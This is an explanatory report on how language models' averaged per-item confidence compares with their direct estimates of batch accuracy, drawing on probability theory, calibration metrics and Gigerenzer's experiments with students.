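# Direct frequency estimates of own accuracy versus averaged per-item confidence in language models

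## The two ways of asking a model how accurate it will be

There are two ways to ask a language model how accurate it will be on a set of questions. A user can ask how sure it is of each answer and average the replies, or ask once how many of the questions it will get right. If the model's judgments are coherent, the two estimates will agree. People's estimates often disagree, because people tend to give a lower figure for the whole set than their confidence in the separate answers implies. Psychologists dispute why.

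Suppose a user wants to estimate a model's overall accuracy on a set of ten trivia questions, called a batch. The user asks the questions one at a time and ends each prompt with "How sure are you of this answer, 0 to 100%?" The model replies 95, 90, 90, 85, 85, 80, 80, 75, 70 and 50. Each number is a per-item confidence, the stated probability that the answer to one question is correct. Their mean, 80%, is the averaged confidence, equivalent to a forecast of eight correct answers out of ten.

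Now the user shows the model all ten questions in a single prompt and asks, "How many of these ten will you get right?" Suppose the model replies 6. This is a direct frequency estimate, a single figure for the number or share of the batch's questions that the model will answer correctly. Psychologists call the averaged figure local confidence and the single figure global confidence. The confidence-frequency gap is the averaged confidence minus the direct frequency estimate for the same batch. Here it is 80% minus 60%, or 20 percentage points.

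Nobody has marked the answers yet. If seven are right, the averaged confidence is ten points too high and the direct estimate is ten points too low. If five are right, both are too high and the direct estimate is closer. If nine are right, both are too low and the averaged confidence is closer. A 20-point gap is compatible with all of these outcomes, so the user cannot tell from its size alone which figure to trust.

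### Why anyone wants the number

Anyone with an answer key can mark the model's replies and needs neither estimate, but most new questions come without a key, and writing one costs money. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), which dates from the era of image classifiers, describes new labels as prohibitively expensive when a model is repeatedly used on new kinds of data. It treats a classifier's average confidence as the natural predictor of its accuracy, but that predictor was too high. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) formally defines the task as using a set of questions without answers to produce an estimate M̂ of the model's true performance M* that minimizes |M̂ − M*|. Its method learns the estimate from statistics of the data, while asking the model is cruder and much cheaper.

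For some purposes, an accuracy estimate only needs to get the order right. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) had language models predict the errors of four other classifiers across 15 domains, then checked whether the predictions ranked the domains by accuracy. The rankings were more reliable when the domains differed substantially in accuracy. An estimate that was ten points too high in every domain would rank them perfectly, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether a model's accuracy was above, say, 90%.

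Other uses need the separate confidences. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) describes a system that runs a cheap local model on most queries and passes a query to an expensive one only when the local model is likely to fail. A direct frequency estimate of "six out of ten" doesn't identify which four to pass on. A total can also be accurate even when some of the individual judgments are wrong. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained a small model to decide, before answering a mathematics question, whether to attempt it or hand it over. One version chose to attempt 82.4% of the questions, and it could answer 81.8% (at least one right answer in five tries). These totals nearly matched because wrong decisions to attempt a question offset wrong decisions to hand one over, but only 79.0% of the individual decisions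 were correct. Errors can cancel in the same way when confidences are averaged.

### Verbalized confidence

Both procedures elicit verbalized confidence, which a model states in its output, as a number or in words, because a prompt asks for it. Researchers can also infer confidence without the model stating it. They can use token probabilities, if they can see them, which are the weights a model computes for each possible next word or piece of a word. They can also use agreement among repeated samples, which is the share of matching answers when they ask the model the same question several times. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call verbalized confidence explicit and the other two measures implicit, and report that token probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence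 does.

A researcher can average any of the three measures of per-item confidence over a batch, but the model has to state a direct frequency estimate. A fair comparison therefore uses verbalized confidence for the individual items too. Otherwise, a researcher could mistake a difference between what the model computes and what it states for a difference between judging items and judging batches.

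*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which averaged confidence depended heavily on how it was elicited. Two models answered 99 trivia questions, and one of them, DeepSeek Flash, got 90.9% right. When it stated a confidence with each answer, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.9 percentage points. ECE is the average absolute difference between stated confidence and accuracy, taken over groups of answers with similar confidence. Averaged confidence can't differ from overall accuracy by more than the ECE, so DeepSeek's was within 2.9 points of its accuracy. When a second call asked for the probability that the same answers were true, the mean was 77.6%, at least ten points lower, even though the model, the answers and the per-item format were unchanged. Agreement among samples had a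 different problem. On four of DeepSeek's nine errors, three further samples all repeated the wrong answer, so this measure assigned full confidence to a mistake.

Meyer and colleagues also reworded the second question without changing its meaning, once as a paraphrase and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The stated confidence in an answer moved by 4.3 to 8.4 points on average, depending on the model and the wording. Increases and decreases partly cancel over a batch, so the averaged confidence moves by at most that much. Still, if an experiment tried only one wording of each format, a gap of three or four points between the two could easily be due to the wording.

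### Choices that cut across the two formats

The prompt writer has several other decisions to make, and can make each one either way with both per-item confidence and direct frequency estimates.

A model can estimate its accuracy before it answers the questions (a prospective estimate) or afterward (a retrospective estimate). Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, call these "in-advance" and "after-the-fact" confidence. They had models state a probability of success for each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, averaged the probabilities into a predicted success rate, and compared it with the share of tasks the models then solved in a separate run. In this report's terms, the predicted rate is a prospective averaged confidence.

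Prospective and retrospective confidence are also about slightly different things. Language models usually draw their answers partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the correctness of a given response from the model's expected accuracy on the question, meaning the share of right answers it would give if it answered the question infinitely many times (approximated with 100 samples per question). If the expected accuracy is 70% and the model happens to answer wrongly, the ideal retrospective confidence in that answer is 0%, while the ideal prospective confidence is 70%. Over a large batch of questions, the lucky and unlucky draws mostly even out, so the two ideals have nearly the same average. This makes it easier to compare averaged confidence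 across experiments that ask for it at different times.

Whether to request answers at all is a separate decision. An answer-free estimate is one the model gives after reading the questions, when the prompt doesn't ask for answers. Every answer-free estimate is prospective, but a prospective estimate need not be answer-free, because a prompt can ask for the estimate first and then the answers. Two older per-item measures differ in a similar way. P(True) is the probability that an answer already given is true, and P(IK), for "I know", is the probability, estimated before the model produces an answer, that it knows the answer.

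Getting a model to estimate its confidence without answering takes explicit instructions. *LLM Microscope* (2025) asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 and told the model to give only the score. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026), which concerns mathematics problems, warned the model, "If you start solving the problem, you are failing the task." Such instructions govern only the visible reply. Reasoning models write out their working before they reply, so they may solve the whole problem there and report a confidence only afterwards. To avoid this, Barkan and colleagues set the allowance for hidden reasoning to zero in their single-step experiment. An experiment that leaves reasoning on has a weaker claim to being answer-free, so this setting is the first detail to check.

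A model can also be asked for its confidence in an answer it did not choose. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) wrote each option of a multiple-choice question into the conversation, sometimes as the model's own earlier reply and sometimes as part of the user's message, and then asked for the model's confidence in that option from 0% to 100%. The researchers recorded the probability of every possible reply in that range instead of the single reply the model printed, so their measure has features of both verbalized confidence and token probabilities.

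The two methods can also differ in whether the questions appear together. A direct frequency estimate for particular questions requires all of them in one prompt. Per-item confidences can come from ten separate prompts or from one prompt that lists ten questions and asks for ten numbers. In the single prompt, easy questions appear alongside hard ones, and the model has its earlier confidences in context when it writes the later ones. If an experimenter collects confidences from separate prompts and the count from a joint prompt, a difference between them may come mostly from presenting the questions together rather than from the format of the reply.

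The last choice is whether to ask for a percentage or a count. A count is coarser. With ten questions, it can express accuracy only in steps of ten percentage points. A model whose confidences average 84% has to answer 8 or 9, and even 8 leaves a four-point gap due only to rounding. With five questions, the steps are 20 points wide. The average rounding error should shrink over many batches, unless the model tends to round in one direction.

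### The grid

Of all these choices, the request for answers is the one most easily mistaken for an effect of format. The reason is visible in the prompts of Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, who tested three models from 2024. Their ordinary per-item prompt tells the model to answer a question and report its confidence in the answer. A "quiz-like" prompt reads, "Answer the following 10 questions and estimate how many were answered correctly". And an answer-free prompt shows ten questions, requests no answers, and has the model choose a number from 0 to 10 for how many it can answer correctly. Crossing the format with the request for answers gives four cells:

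| | Answers requested | No answers requested |
|---|---|---|
| **Per item, then averaged** | "Answer this question. How sure are you of the answer?" Xu and colleagues, ordinary prompt; Meyer and colleagues; *LLM Microscope*, prompt with answer | "How likely are you to get this question right? Do not answer it." Barkan and colleagues; *LLM Microscope*, prompt without answer |
| **Whole batch, one number** | "Answer these ten questions. How many did you get right?" Xu and colleagues, quiz-like prompt | "How many of these ten can you get right? Do not answer them." Xu and colleagues, answer-free prompt |

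Cells in the same column differ in format, and cells in the same row differ in whether the model had to answer. Diagonal cells differ in both, so if the answer-free count is lower than the averaged confidence from the ordinary prompt, the cause may be the count, the absence of answers, or both. Xu and colleagues can partly separate these causes because their quiz-like prompt shares a column with the ordinary prompt and a row with the answer-free one. However, they had no per-item prompt without answers, so they cannot compare formats in the right-hand column. *LLM Microscope* has both cells of the top row and neither of the bottom.

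The first question about language models is whether the two estimates differ. That means checking, within a column of the grid and for the same batch, whether the confidence-frequency gap is further from zero than rewording or rounding would make it, and in which direction. The second question is which estimate is closer, by absolute difference, to the accuracy the model then achieves. Answering one question does not answer the other. For example, if a model put both estimates at 90% on a batch where it got half the questions right, the gap would be zero, but both estimates would be 40 percentage points too high.

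## What probability theory requires of the two estimates

Anyone who states a confidence for each of ten answers has already committed to an expected score, even if nobody asks for one. Let p₁ be the probability that the first answer is correct, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on up to p_N. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected score on the first question is then 1 × p₁ + 0 × (1 − p₁), which is just p₁. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so for S, the number correct:

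E[S] = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

Dividing both sides by N gives the expected share correct on the left and the averaged confidence on the right. The two are equal for any coherent judge, meaning one whose probabilities obey the axioms of probability theory. The philosopher Dorst, in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, derives the same result for opinions in general: someone who is 80% confident in each of a set of claims must estimate that 80% of them are true.

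The derivation doesn't assume that the errors are independent. Dependence changes how widely the score varies around its mean, but not the mean itself. For example, a model might have 60% confidence in each of two answers. If the errors are independent, the chance that both answers are right is 36% and the chance that exactly one is right is 48%, so the expected number of right answers is 0.72 + 0.48 = 1.2. If the answers are always right or wrong together, the chance that both are right is 60% and the chance that exactly one is right is zero, so the expected number is again 1.2.

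The identity assumes that one judge makes both estimates from the same evidence, so it strictly applies only when the model gives the confidences and the count in the same context.

Both sides of the equation come from the judge, so a researcher can measure the gap between them without marking the answers. The researcher needs marked answers only to decide which estimate is better. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on six questions, 80% on two and 70% on two. The expected number of correct answers is 5.7 + 1.6 + 1.4 = 8.7 out of 10, an averaged confidence of 87%. The model also predicts directly that it got 7 out of 10 right, so the gap is 17 percentage points. If six answers are right, the averaged confidence was 27 points too high and the direct frequency estimate was 10 points too high.

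### When a coherent judge may report a different number

The question "How many of these ten will you get right?" doesn't specify which number to report. The identity concerns the mean, but a judge might have good reason to report the median or the mode instead. Reporting the median, the count the judge has at least an even chance of reaching and at least an even chance of not exceeding, minimizes the average size of the error. Reporting the mode, the most likely count, gives the best chance of being exactly right.

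If the errors are independent, it makes little difference whether a judge reports the mean, median or mode of the number correct. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, survey results on the number of successes in independent trials with unequal probabilities, which is the situation of a judge with ten different confidences. Under a result they call Darroch's rule, the mode differs from the mean by at most 1, and they point to a similar result for the median. A difference of one question is 10 percentage points in a batch of ten and 2 points in a batch of fifty. In two experiments that Gigerenzer reports in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), people's gaps between the two estimates on batches of fifty were 15 and 20 points, far too large to be explained by the choice of mean, median or mode if the errors were independent.

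If errors are independent, the stated confidences in the worked example imply a 23% chance of ten right, 39% of nine, 26% of eight and 12% of seven or fewer. The mode and median are both 9, and the mean of 8.7 rounds to 9. A coherent judge could therefore report 9 and show a gap of −3 points. Reporting the mode, median or rounded mean would raise the count above 8.7, so that choice doesn't explain why the model answered 7.

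Dependent errors allow much larger differences. Dorst describes an urn that holds 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone draws one coin and tosses it ten times. The right confidence in heads is 60% for every toss, so the expected number of heads is six, but the coin will land heads either ten times or not at all. Ten is both the mode and the median, so a coherent judge could report 10 out of 10, which is 40 points above its averaged confidence. With 40 two-headed coins and 60 two-tailed ones, it could report 0, which is 40 points below. A batch of ten questions can behave like these tosses if, for example, they are all about one long document that the model has either understood or misread.

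Dependence can't explain every low count, though. In the worked example, the confidences sum to 8.7, so they imply a mean score of 8.7 whatever the dependence between items. For 7 to be the median, the model would need at least a 50% chance of scoring 7 or lower, and its mean would be at most 8.5 even if it scored 10 the rest of the time. For 7 to be the mode, no other count could be more likely, and the mean would be at most 8.67, reached with equal chances of 7, 9 and 10. Both limits are below 8.7, so no pattern of dependence makes 7 the median or the mode.

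The median can fall further below the mean when confidence is lower. At an averaged confidence of 67%, the figure in one of Gigerenzer's experiments, the median could in principle be as low as 34%. The participants' estimates averaged 52%, so arithmetic alone doesn't rule out dependence. But a person with a mean of 67% and a median of 52% would have to expect a lopsided set of outcomes, with an even chance of scoring 52% or less and an average score of at least 82% otherwise. An experimenter can avoid the ambiguity by asking for the probability of each possible number of correct answers and computing the mean from the replies.

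### Single cases and frequencies

Gigerenzer, a psychologist, raises a more basic objection in the same chapter. He argues that people do not violate probability theory when their confidence in a single answer differs from the share of answers they get right in the long run. On the frequentist interpretation, which he describes as dominant among statisticians, a probability is a relative frequency in a long series of cases. The mathematician Richard von Mises held that the word "probability", when it refers to a single event, "has no meaning at all for us". On this view, "I am 90% sure that this answer is right" expresses a feeling of confidence, which cannot be meaningfully compared with a frequency.

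Gigerenzer adds that even the subjectivists, the frequentists' main opponents, wouldn't call the mismatch an error. For Bruno de Finetti, a probability is a person's degree of belief, which later experience can't prove wrong, and the only test of rationality is whether the person's degrees of belief are consistent with one another.

That is a defense of a judge whose confidence averages 87% and who then gets 60% right, but not of the judge in the worked example, whose confidences add up to 8.7 and whose expected score is 7. Both figures are the judge's own beliefs about the same ten answers, and de Finetti's test is whether such beliefs are consistent with each other. The identity therefore gives a subjectivist a reason to call the confidence-frequency gap an error, even though they may refuse to call overestimation one. A strict frequentist can still reply that the ten confidences aren't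 probabilities, so there is nothing to add up, but then there is no reason to read their average as a forecast of accuracy either.

*Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* (Vranas, 2000) cites three arguments that confidences should obey the probability axioms. The first starts from conditions on rational preference, such as transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C), and proves that a person who meets them acts on coherent probabilities. The second, due to the philosopher James Joyce, is that for any incoherent set of confidences, some coherent set is more accurate however the facts turn out. The third, the Dutch book argument, shows that a person with incoherent confidences can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

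The worked example gives a simple Dutch book. Suppose the model treats its expectations as fair prices. It pays 95 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the first answer is right, and buys a ticket on each of the other nine answers at the matching price, for a total of $8.70. It also sells, for $7, a promise to pay $1 for every right answer in the batch. The tickets return exactly what the model owes under the promise, so it loses $1.70 however many answers are right. The bet works only if 7 is the model's expected score, since a median or a mode is not a fair price. Vranas claims only that someone who rejects the norm must answer Dutch book arguments, not that the arguments are conclusive.

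Gigerenzer (2001), in *Content-blind norms, no norms, or good norms?*, replies that he is not a strict frequentist and never denied that there are norms for single cases. He objects that a single-case probability doesn't specify its reference class, the set of similar cases it refers to. A psychiatrist he knew told patients that they had a 30–50% probability of a sexual side effect from Prozac. The psychiatrist meant 30–50% of patients, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. In an experiment Gigerenzer cites, forensic specialists read about violent patients. Some judged the probability that a given patient would be violent again, and others judged how many of 100 similar patients would be. Where the probability judgments were around 30%, the frequency judgments were around 20 in 100. He argues that neither judge has to be reasoning badly,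 since one might imagine a hundred similar men and the other might imagine the same man released a hundred times.

This objection is a good one when the frequency question is about "cases like this one", but it is much weaker for the batch question, because the model is counting the same ten answers it rated, and each is either right or wrong. A judge may well think of different reference classes for the two figures, which could explain the gap but wouldn't make the figures consistent.

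Kahneman and Tversky (1996), whose research on errors of judgment Gigerenzer was attacking, offer a defense in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that doesn't depend on any interpretation of probability. In most confidence experiments, they point out, participants are told to choose numbers that match their expected accuracy, so a participant who shows overconfidence either expected too much or misused the scale. They add that a patient whose surgeon is 99% confident of his recovery would be upset to learn that such predictions come true only 75% of the time. For a language model, the strength of this defense depends on the prompt. If the prompt says that answers with a confidence of 80% should be right 80% of the time, the per-item numbers are explicitly about expected accuracy. If it only asks "How sure are you?", a model that uses the scale differently hasn't broken any instruction.

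### Scoring the estimates

A user with a set of marked answers can score both estimates without settling that dispute. The simplest score is the signed error, which is the estimate minus the accuracy achieved, so it is positive for overestimation and negative for underestimation. Averaging it across batches shows whether the estimate tends to run too high or too low, but errors in opposite directions cancel. An estimate that is 20 points too high on one batch and 20 too low on the next has an average signed error of zero. The mean absolute error drops the signs before averaging, so it measures how far off the estimate usually is, which in this example is 20 points.

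Researchers who study language models more often report ECE, and they weight each confidence group by the number of answers in it. The worked example fixed only the total of six right answers. The ECE also depends on which six, as two possible cases show:

| Stated confidence | Questions | Right in case A | Confidence minus accuracy | Right in case B | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
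| 95% | 6 | 4 | +28 | 3 | +45 |
| 80% | 2 | 1 | +30 | 1 | +30 |
| 70% | 2 | 1 | +20 | 2 | −30 |
| **ECE** | 10 | | **27** | | **39** |

The averaged confidence is 27 points too high in both cases. In case A, every group errs in the same direction, so the ECE is also 27. In case B, the model is underconfident in the 70% group, which offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere when all ten confidences are averaged. ECE averages the absolute values of the groups' errors, so they can't offset each other, and the result is 39. The gap between averaged confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE because the absolute value of a sum is never greater than the sum of the absolute values. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) proves a version of this bound for classifiers.

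The ECE also depends on how the questions are grouped. If all ten form one group, it is 27 points in both cases. Splitting a group can only raise the ECE or leave it unchanged. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) proves that the ECE can't exceed the average absolute difference between each confidence and its own result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which is 41 points in case A and 46 in case B.

A model's published ECE may thus be far larger than the error of its averaged confidence, and it doesn't show the direction of that error. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes that a nonzero ECE can reflect a mix of over- and underconfidence. Comparing a model's ECE with the absolute error of its direct frequency estimate would also be unfair, because ECE counts errors that cancel within the batch, and a single batch figure can't be penalized for those. A fair comparison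 uses the absolute error of the averaged confidence instead of ECE.

Neither ECE nor absolute error measures whether confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that a model that is usually correct can get a low ECE by giving every answer the same high confidence. AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 58% in case A and 33% in case B, where the least confident answers were all correct. A direct frequency estimate is a single figure for the whole batch, so its AUROC would be 50%, the same as guessing.

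### Luck in small batches

Even an ideal estimate will usually miss the score on a small batch. If a model has a 60% chance of getting each of ten questions right, with independent errors, the ideal forecast is 60%. The model gets exactly six right only 25% of the time, and the forecast misses by an average of 12 points. The average miss falls to about 5.5 points with 50 questions and about 4 with 100. In an experiment that uses batches of ten, chance alone should therefore produce an average absolute error of roughly 12 points for either estimate.

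Chance raises a measured ECE even more, because each group is smaller than the batch. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) gives a formula for the expected absolute difference in a group, which is above zero even when confidence and true accuracy are equal. If the ten confidences in the worked example were perfectly calibrated and the errors independent, the averaged confidence would differ from the score by about 8 points on average, but the measured ECE would average about 15.

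Both estimates are measured against the same score, so some of the effect of luck cancels out when a researcher compares them. The less accurate estimate can still be closer to the score by chance. Suppose the model's true accuracy in the worked example were 80%. The averaged confidence of 87% would be 7 points off and the direct estimate of 70% would be 10 points off, but the direct estimate would be closer to the score whenever the model got seven or fewer right, which would happen in 32% of batches.

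The actual score of six is more informative. If the stated confidences were right and the errors independent, the model would score six or lower only about 2% of the time. If its true chance on every question were 70%, it would do so 35% of the time. One batch of ten is fairly strong evidence against these confidences, but weak evidence about whether 70% is a good estimate or just a less inaccurate one. If the errors were dependent, the evidence would be weaker on both points, since misreading a single document could make several answers wrong.

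Either estimate can be compared with the result of marking a small random sample of answers. If a model's accuracy on a large set of questions is 70%, the share correct among 25 randomly chosen answers has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 25), or about 9 percentage points, and a mean absolute error of about 7 points. An estimate that misses the model's true accuracy by an average of 10 points is only about as good as marking 13 answers, and one that misses by an average of 27 points is slightly better than marking two.

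## Experiments in which people gave lower frequencies than confidences

The best-known measurements of the confidence-frequency gap in people come from two experiments with German university students. For about fifteen years before those experiments, psychologists had been giving people questions with two possible answers and asking how confident they were in each reply, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. Average confidence exceeded accuracy. Rewards, warnings and clearer instructions did little to reduce the overestimation, and many psychologists attributed it to faulty reasoning or wishful thinking. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) proposed that people judge their own knowledge quite well and that the overestimation came from how experimenters chose their questions. Their theory also predicted that the same people, if asked how many answers they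 had gotten right, would give a much lower figure than their confidences implied, and that on typical quiz questions this figure would be about right.

### One reference class for the answer, another for the count

Some people asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants can answer from memory. If they recall that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn has more than 290,000, they answer "Bonn" and state 100% confidence. This is rare in general-knowledge tests. The psychologists Allwood and Montgomery estimated that people solved about 19% of their questions from memory alone.

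Everyone else has to infer the answer from a cue, a fact that tends to go with size among German cities. One cue is having a soccer team in the Bundesliga, the top German league. Among pairs of West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants where only one city had a team in the 1988/89 season, the city with the team was larger in 91% of pairs. A person who has absorbed this regularity will choose the city with the team and be 91% confident. Both the answer and the confidence come from the percentage the person has learned, known in the theory as cue validity.

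The soccer cue doesn't distinguish Heidelberg from Bonn, because neither had a team. In the theory, the person then tries other cues in order of validity, such as whether one city is a state capital or has a shorter license-plate code, and stops at the first one that distinguishes the two cities. If no cue does, the person guesses and states 50% confidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues call the combination of the reference class, the quantity to be inferred, the cues and their validities a probabilistic mental model.

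Answering "How many of the last 50 questions do you think you answered correctly?" requires the same kind of inference as comparing Heidelberg with Bonn, but the person infers a number of correct answers. The reference class is sets of general-knowledge questions that the person has met in similar tests, instead of German cities, and the natural cue is how well they did on those sets. Neither this cue nor the knowledge that Bundesliga cities are large helps with the other task.

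The paper illustrates the consequences with two wine tasters, K and O. K offers O a bottle from his cellar if O guesses where the grapes grew. Suppose the cues O relies on point to the right region for 80% of wines in general, so O is 80% confident in a typical guess. But K sometimes picks an odd bottle to test him, and O is right only 60% of the time. O knows about this habit and, when asked how often he is right in the long run, says 60%. His averaged confidence is 20 points too high, but his direct frequency estimate is correct. Then K starts buying a representative sample of French reds without telling O. O is now right 80% of the time, so his confidences are accurate. But he still expects tricks and says 60%, which is 20 points too low.

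Quiz questions are not usually a random sample of the possible questions. A test-writer is more likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, than to ask the same about Berlin and Rome. Gigerenzer and colleagues knew of no earlier confidence experiment that had defined a domain and drawn its questions at random. They predicted that this selection would make people's average confidence too high, while their direct estimates of how many questions they had answered correctly would be accurate. For a representative set of questions, they predicted that average confidence would be accurate and direct estimates would be too low.

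Both predictions assume that people have learned the cue validities correctly and know how they usually do on tests. The authors argue that if those assumptions fail, both estimates may rise or fall, but the direct estimate will still be lower. That follows only if the two errors are similar in size. Someone who remembers doing much better on past quizzes than they did could show no gap between the two estimates.

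O is also incoherent, because O's expected score should equal the sum of O's confidences and doesn't. Any bottle might be one of the odd ones, so if O treats confidences as probabilities, knowing K's habit should lower O's confidence in every guess. According to the theory, O doesn't do this because K's habits are not a fact about wine regions, so they never come up as a cue while O is tasting.

### City sizes and general knowledge

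The participants in the first experiment were 80 students at the University of Konstanz. For the selected set, the researchers took 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. For the representative set, they listed all 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random, and asked about every possible pair, which made 300 questions. The students marked their confidence after each answer, in one of seven categories from 50% to 100%, and after each block of 50 questions they estimated how many they had gotten right. Each student made both kinds of estimate after answering, and about the same answers, so a difference between the two can't come from having answered the questions before one estimate but not the other.

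On the selected set, the students got 52.9% right, and their averaged confidence was 66.7%. Even the answers they marked as 100% certain were right only 72.4% of the time. Their counts were too low by an average of 1.2 questions out of 50, which puts the direct frequency estimate at about 50.5% and the gap at about 16 points. (The 15-point gap in Gigerenzer's chapter of the same year probably comes from subtracting 1.2 percentage points instead of 1.2 questions.)

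On the city pairs, participants' average confidence was 70.8%, close to their accuracy of 71.7%. But they underestimated how many questions they had answered correctly by about 9 out of 50. Their direct frequency estimate was therefore about 53%, about 18 points below their average confidence.

The direct estimate was lower than the averaged confidence in both sets, by nearly the same amount. It was more accurate only in the selected set. On the city pairs it was more than 18 points off, while the averaged confidence was almost exactly right. Gigerenzer and colleagues explicitly deny that their results support other psychologists' suggestion that people are generally more accurate when they judge frequencies. In their view, frequency judgments and confidences can both go wrong because the questions don't represent the class from which the person is generalizing.

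Accuracy was 19 points higher on the city pairs than on the selected set, but people's direct estimates were less than 3 points higher. This small difference is what one would expect if people were recalling their usual test results, but it undercuts another of the paper's arguments, that the accurate estimates on the selected set show that people know how hard a task is. A student who said "about half" regardless of the questions would also have been nearly right on the selected set and far too low on the cities.

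Some of the estimates were below chance. The first student estimated 28, 30, 23, 25, 23 and 23 correct on the six blocks of city questions, when guessing would have produced about 25 per block, and actually got between 32 and 40. Anyone who estimates 23 out of 50 either thinks the questions were misleading or is counting only the answers they knew and forgetting that half of their guesses should be right. The theory accounts for only the first of these explanations.

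The two sets also differed in how many students erred in each direction. On the cities, 71 of the 80 students underestimated their score and 8 overestimated it. On the selected set, 44 underestimated, 35 overestimated and one was exactly right. The average error of 1.2 questions on the selected set is therefore partly due to opposite errors cancelling out, and an individual student's estimate may have been much less accurate than the group's average.

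The two sets differed in topic as well as in how the researchers chose the questions. To test whether topic explained the difference in overconfidence, they picked 50 city questions that matched the 50 general-knowledge questions in difficulty, item by item. The students were as overconfident on this subset as on the general-knowledge set, so topic doesn't explain the difference. But matching the difficulty meant choosing city pairs that many students got wrong, so the test can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of difficulty. Later critics argued that difficulty was the real cause.

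The researchers also tried two standard remedies for overconfidence. They warned half of the students that people usually overestimate their knowledge, and promised half of each group a prize of 20 marks or a bottle of champagne for the best performance. The warning made no detectable difference. The prize raised overestimation by 3.6 points on average without improving accuracy. Both effects are small compared with the gaps of 16 and 18 points. Those gaps are hard to explain by vanity or wishful thinking, because a person who wants to have done well should also give a high count.

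### Estimates for each level of confidence

At the end of the session, the students saw the confidence scale again and estimated, for each category, what percentage of the answers they had put there were correct. This is a third kind of estimate. It is about frequencies, like the count, but it reminds the person of the confidences. The results cover all 350 questions:

| Stated confidence | Estimated % correct | Actual % correct | Estimate minus actual |
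|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.0 | 88.8 | +4.2 |
| 91–99% | 82.7 | 81.6 | +1.1 |
| 81–90% | 73.1 | 74.6 | −1.5 |
| 71–80% | 64.3 | 70.1 | −5.8 |
| 61–70% | 57.3 | 65.6 | −8.3 |
| 51–60% | 53.7 | 63.3 | −9.6 |
| 50% | 49.8 | 56.3 | −6.5 |
| **All answers** | **64.8** | **69.1** | **−4.2** |

The students estimated that about 64% of the answers they were 75% sure of were right. For confidences between 65% and 95%, the estimated frequency was a fairly constant 0.87 times the stated confidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary people distinguish a confidence from a frequency, as some statisticians do. They attribute the overestimation in the top category to answers that people had misremembered.

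Over the same 350 answers, the averaged confidence is about 70%, and the counts after each block come to about 53%. The estimates by category average 64.8%, about two-thirds of the way from the counts to the averaged confidence. The category estimates and the counts are both frequencies, yet they differ by 12 points, and the paper acknowledges that the underestimation was weaker here than its theory predicted. So asking for a frequency doesn't by itself produce a figure as low as the counts. The estimate also depends on what people have in mind when they give it, and a list of their own confidence levels seems to pull it toward those levels.

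### Whether the response scale could explain the gap

The second experiment, with 97 new students, tested three ways the form of the replies might produce the gap. It used the same two kinds of question, but the researchers drew 21 cities, which made 210 pairs.

The simplest possible explanation for the gap was that students in Experiment 1 had not understood a confidence as a forecast of accuracy. In Experiment 2, the researchers told students, orally and in writing, that X% of the answers to which they gave a probability of X% should be correct, but the gap remained. The table below shows the results of both experiments. The rows for Experiment 2 cover only the students who, as in Experiment 1, gave a count after every 50 questions, about a quarter of the 97.

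| | Accuracy | Averaged confidence | Direct frequency estimate | Gap | Error of averaged confidence | Error of direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, selected | 52.9 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 16.2 | +13.8 | −2.4 |
| Experiment 1, representative | 71.7 | 70.8 | 53.2 | 17.6 | −0.9 | −18.5 |
| Experiment 2, selected | 56.8 | 71.0 | 52.0 | 19.0 | +14.2 | −4.8 |
| Experiment 2, representative | 74.5 | 79.2 | 63.5 | 15.7 | +4.7 | −11.0 |

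The pattern is the same but less clear. On the representative set, averaged confidence was now almost 5 points too high, and the direct estimate was 11 points too low. The direct estimates also varied more between question sets. They were 11.5 points higher on the representative set than on the selected set, so these students weren't just saying "about half" each time. Of the 97 students, 82 had a positive gap on the selected set and 83 on the representative set.

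The students again estimated the percentage correct in each confidence category, and 67 of them gave less than 100% for the answers they had marked as 100% certain. When the researchers pointed out that these students were admitting to having broken the instruction, most replied that they had been certain of each answer but also knew that some would turn out wrong, and they couldn't tell which ones to mark down. Under probability theory, they should have lowered all of the confidences a little. When asked how they had arrived at a confidence, most students cited cues, such as a city's location in the industrial Ruhr region, where most cities are large. The interviews gave no sign that students had used their expected test score. This is some of the most direct evidence for the theory's claim that the two judgments rest on different information, although people's reports of how they reached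 a judgment may be unreliable.

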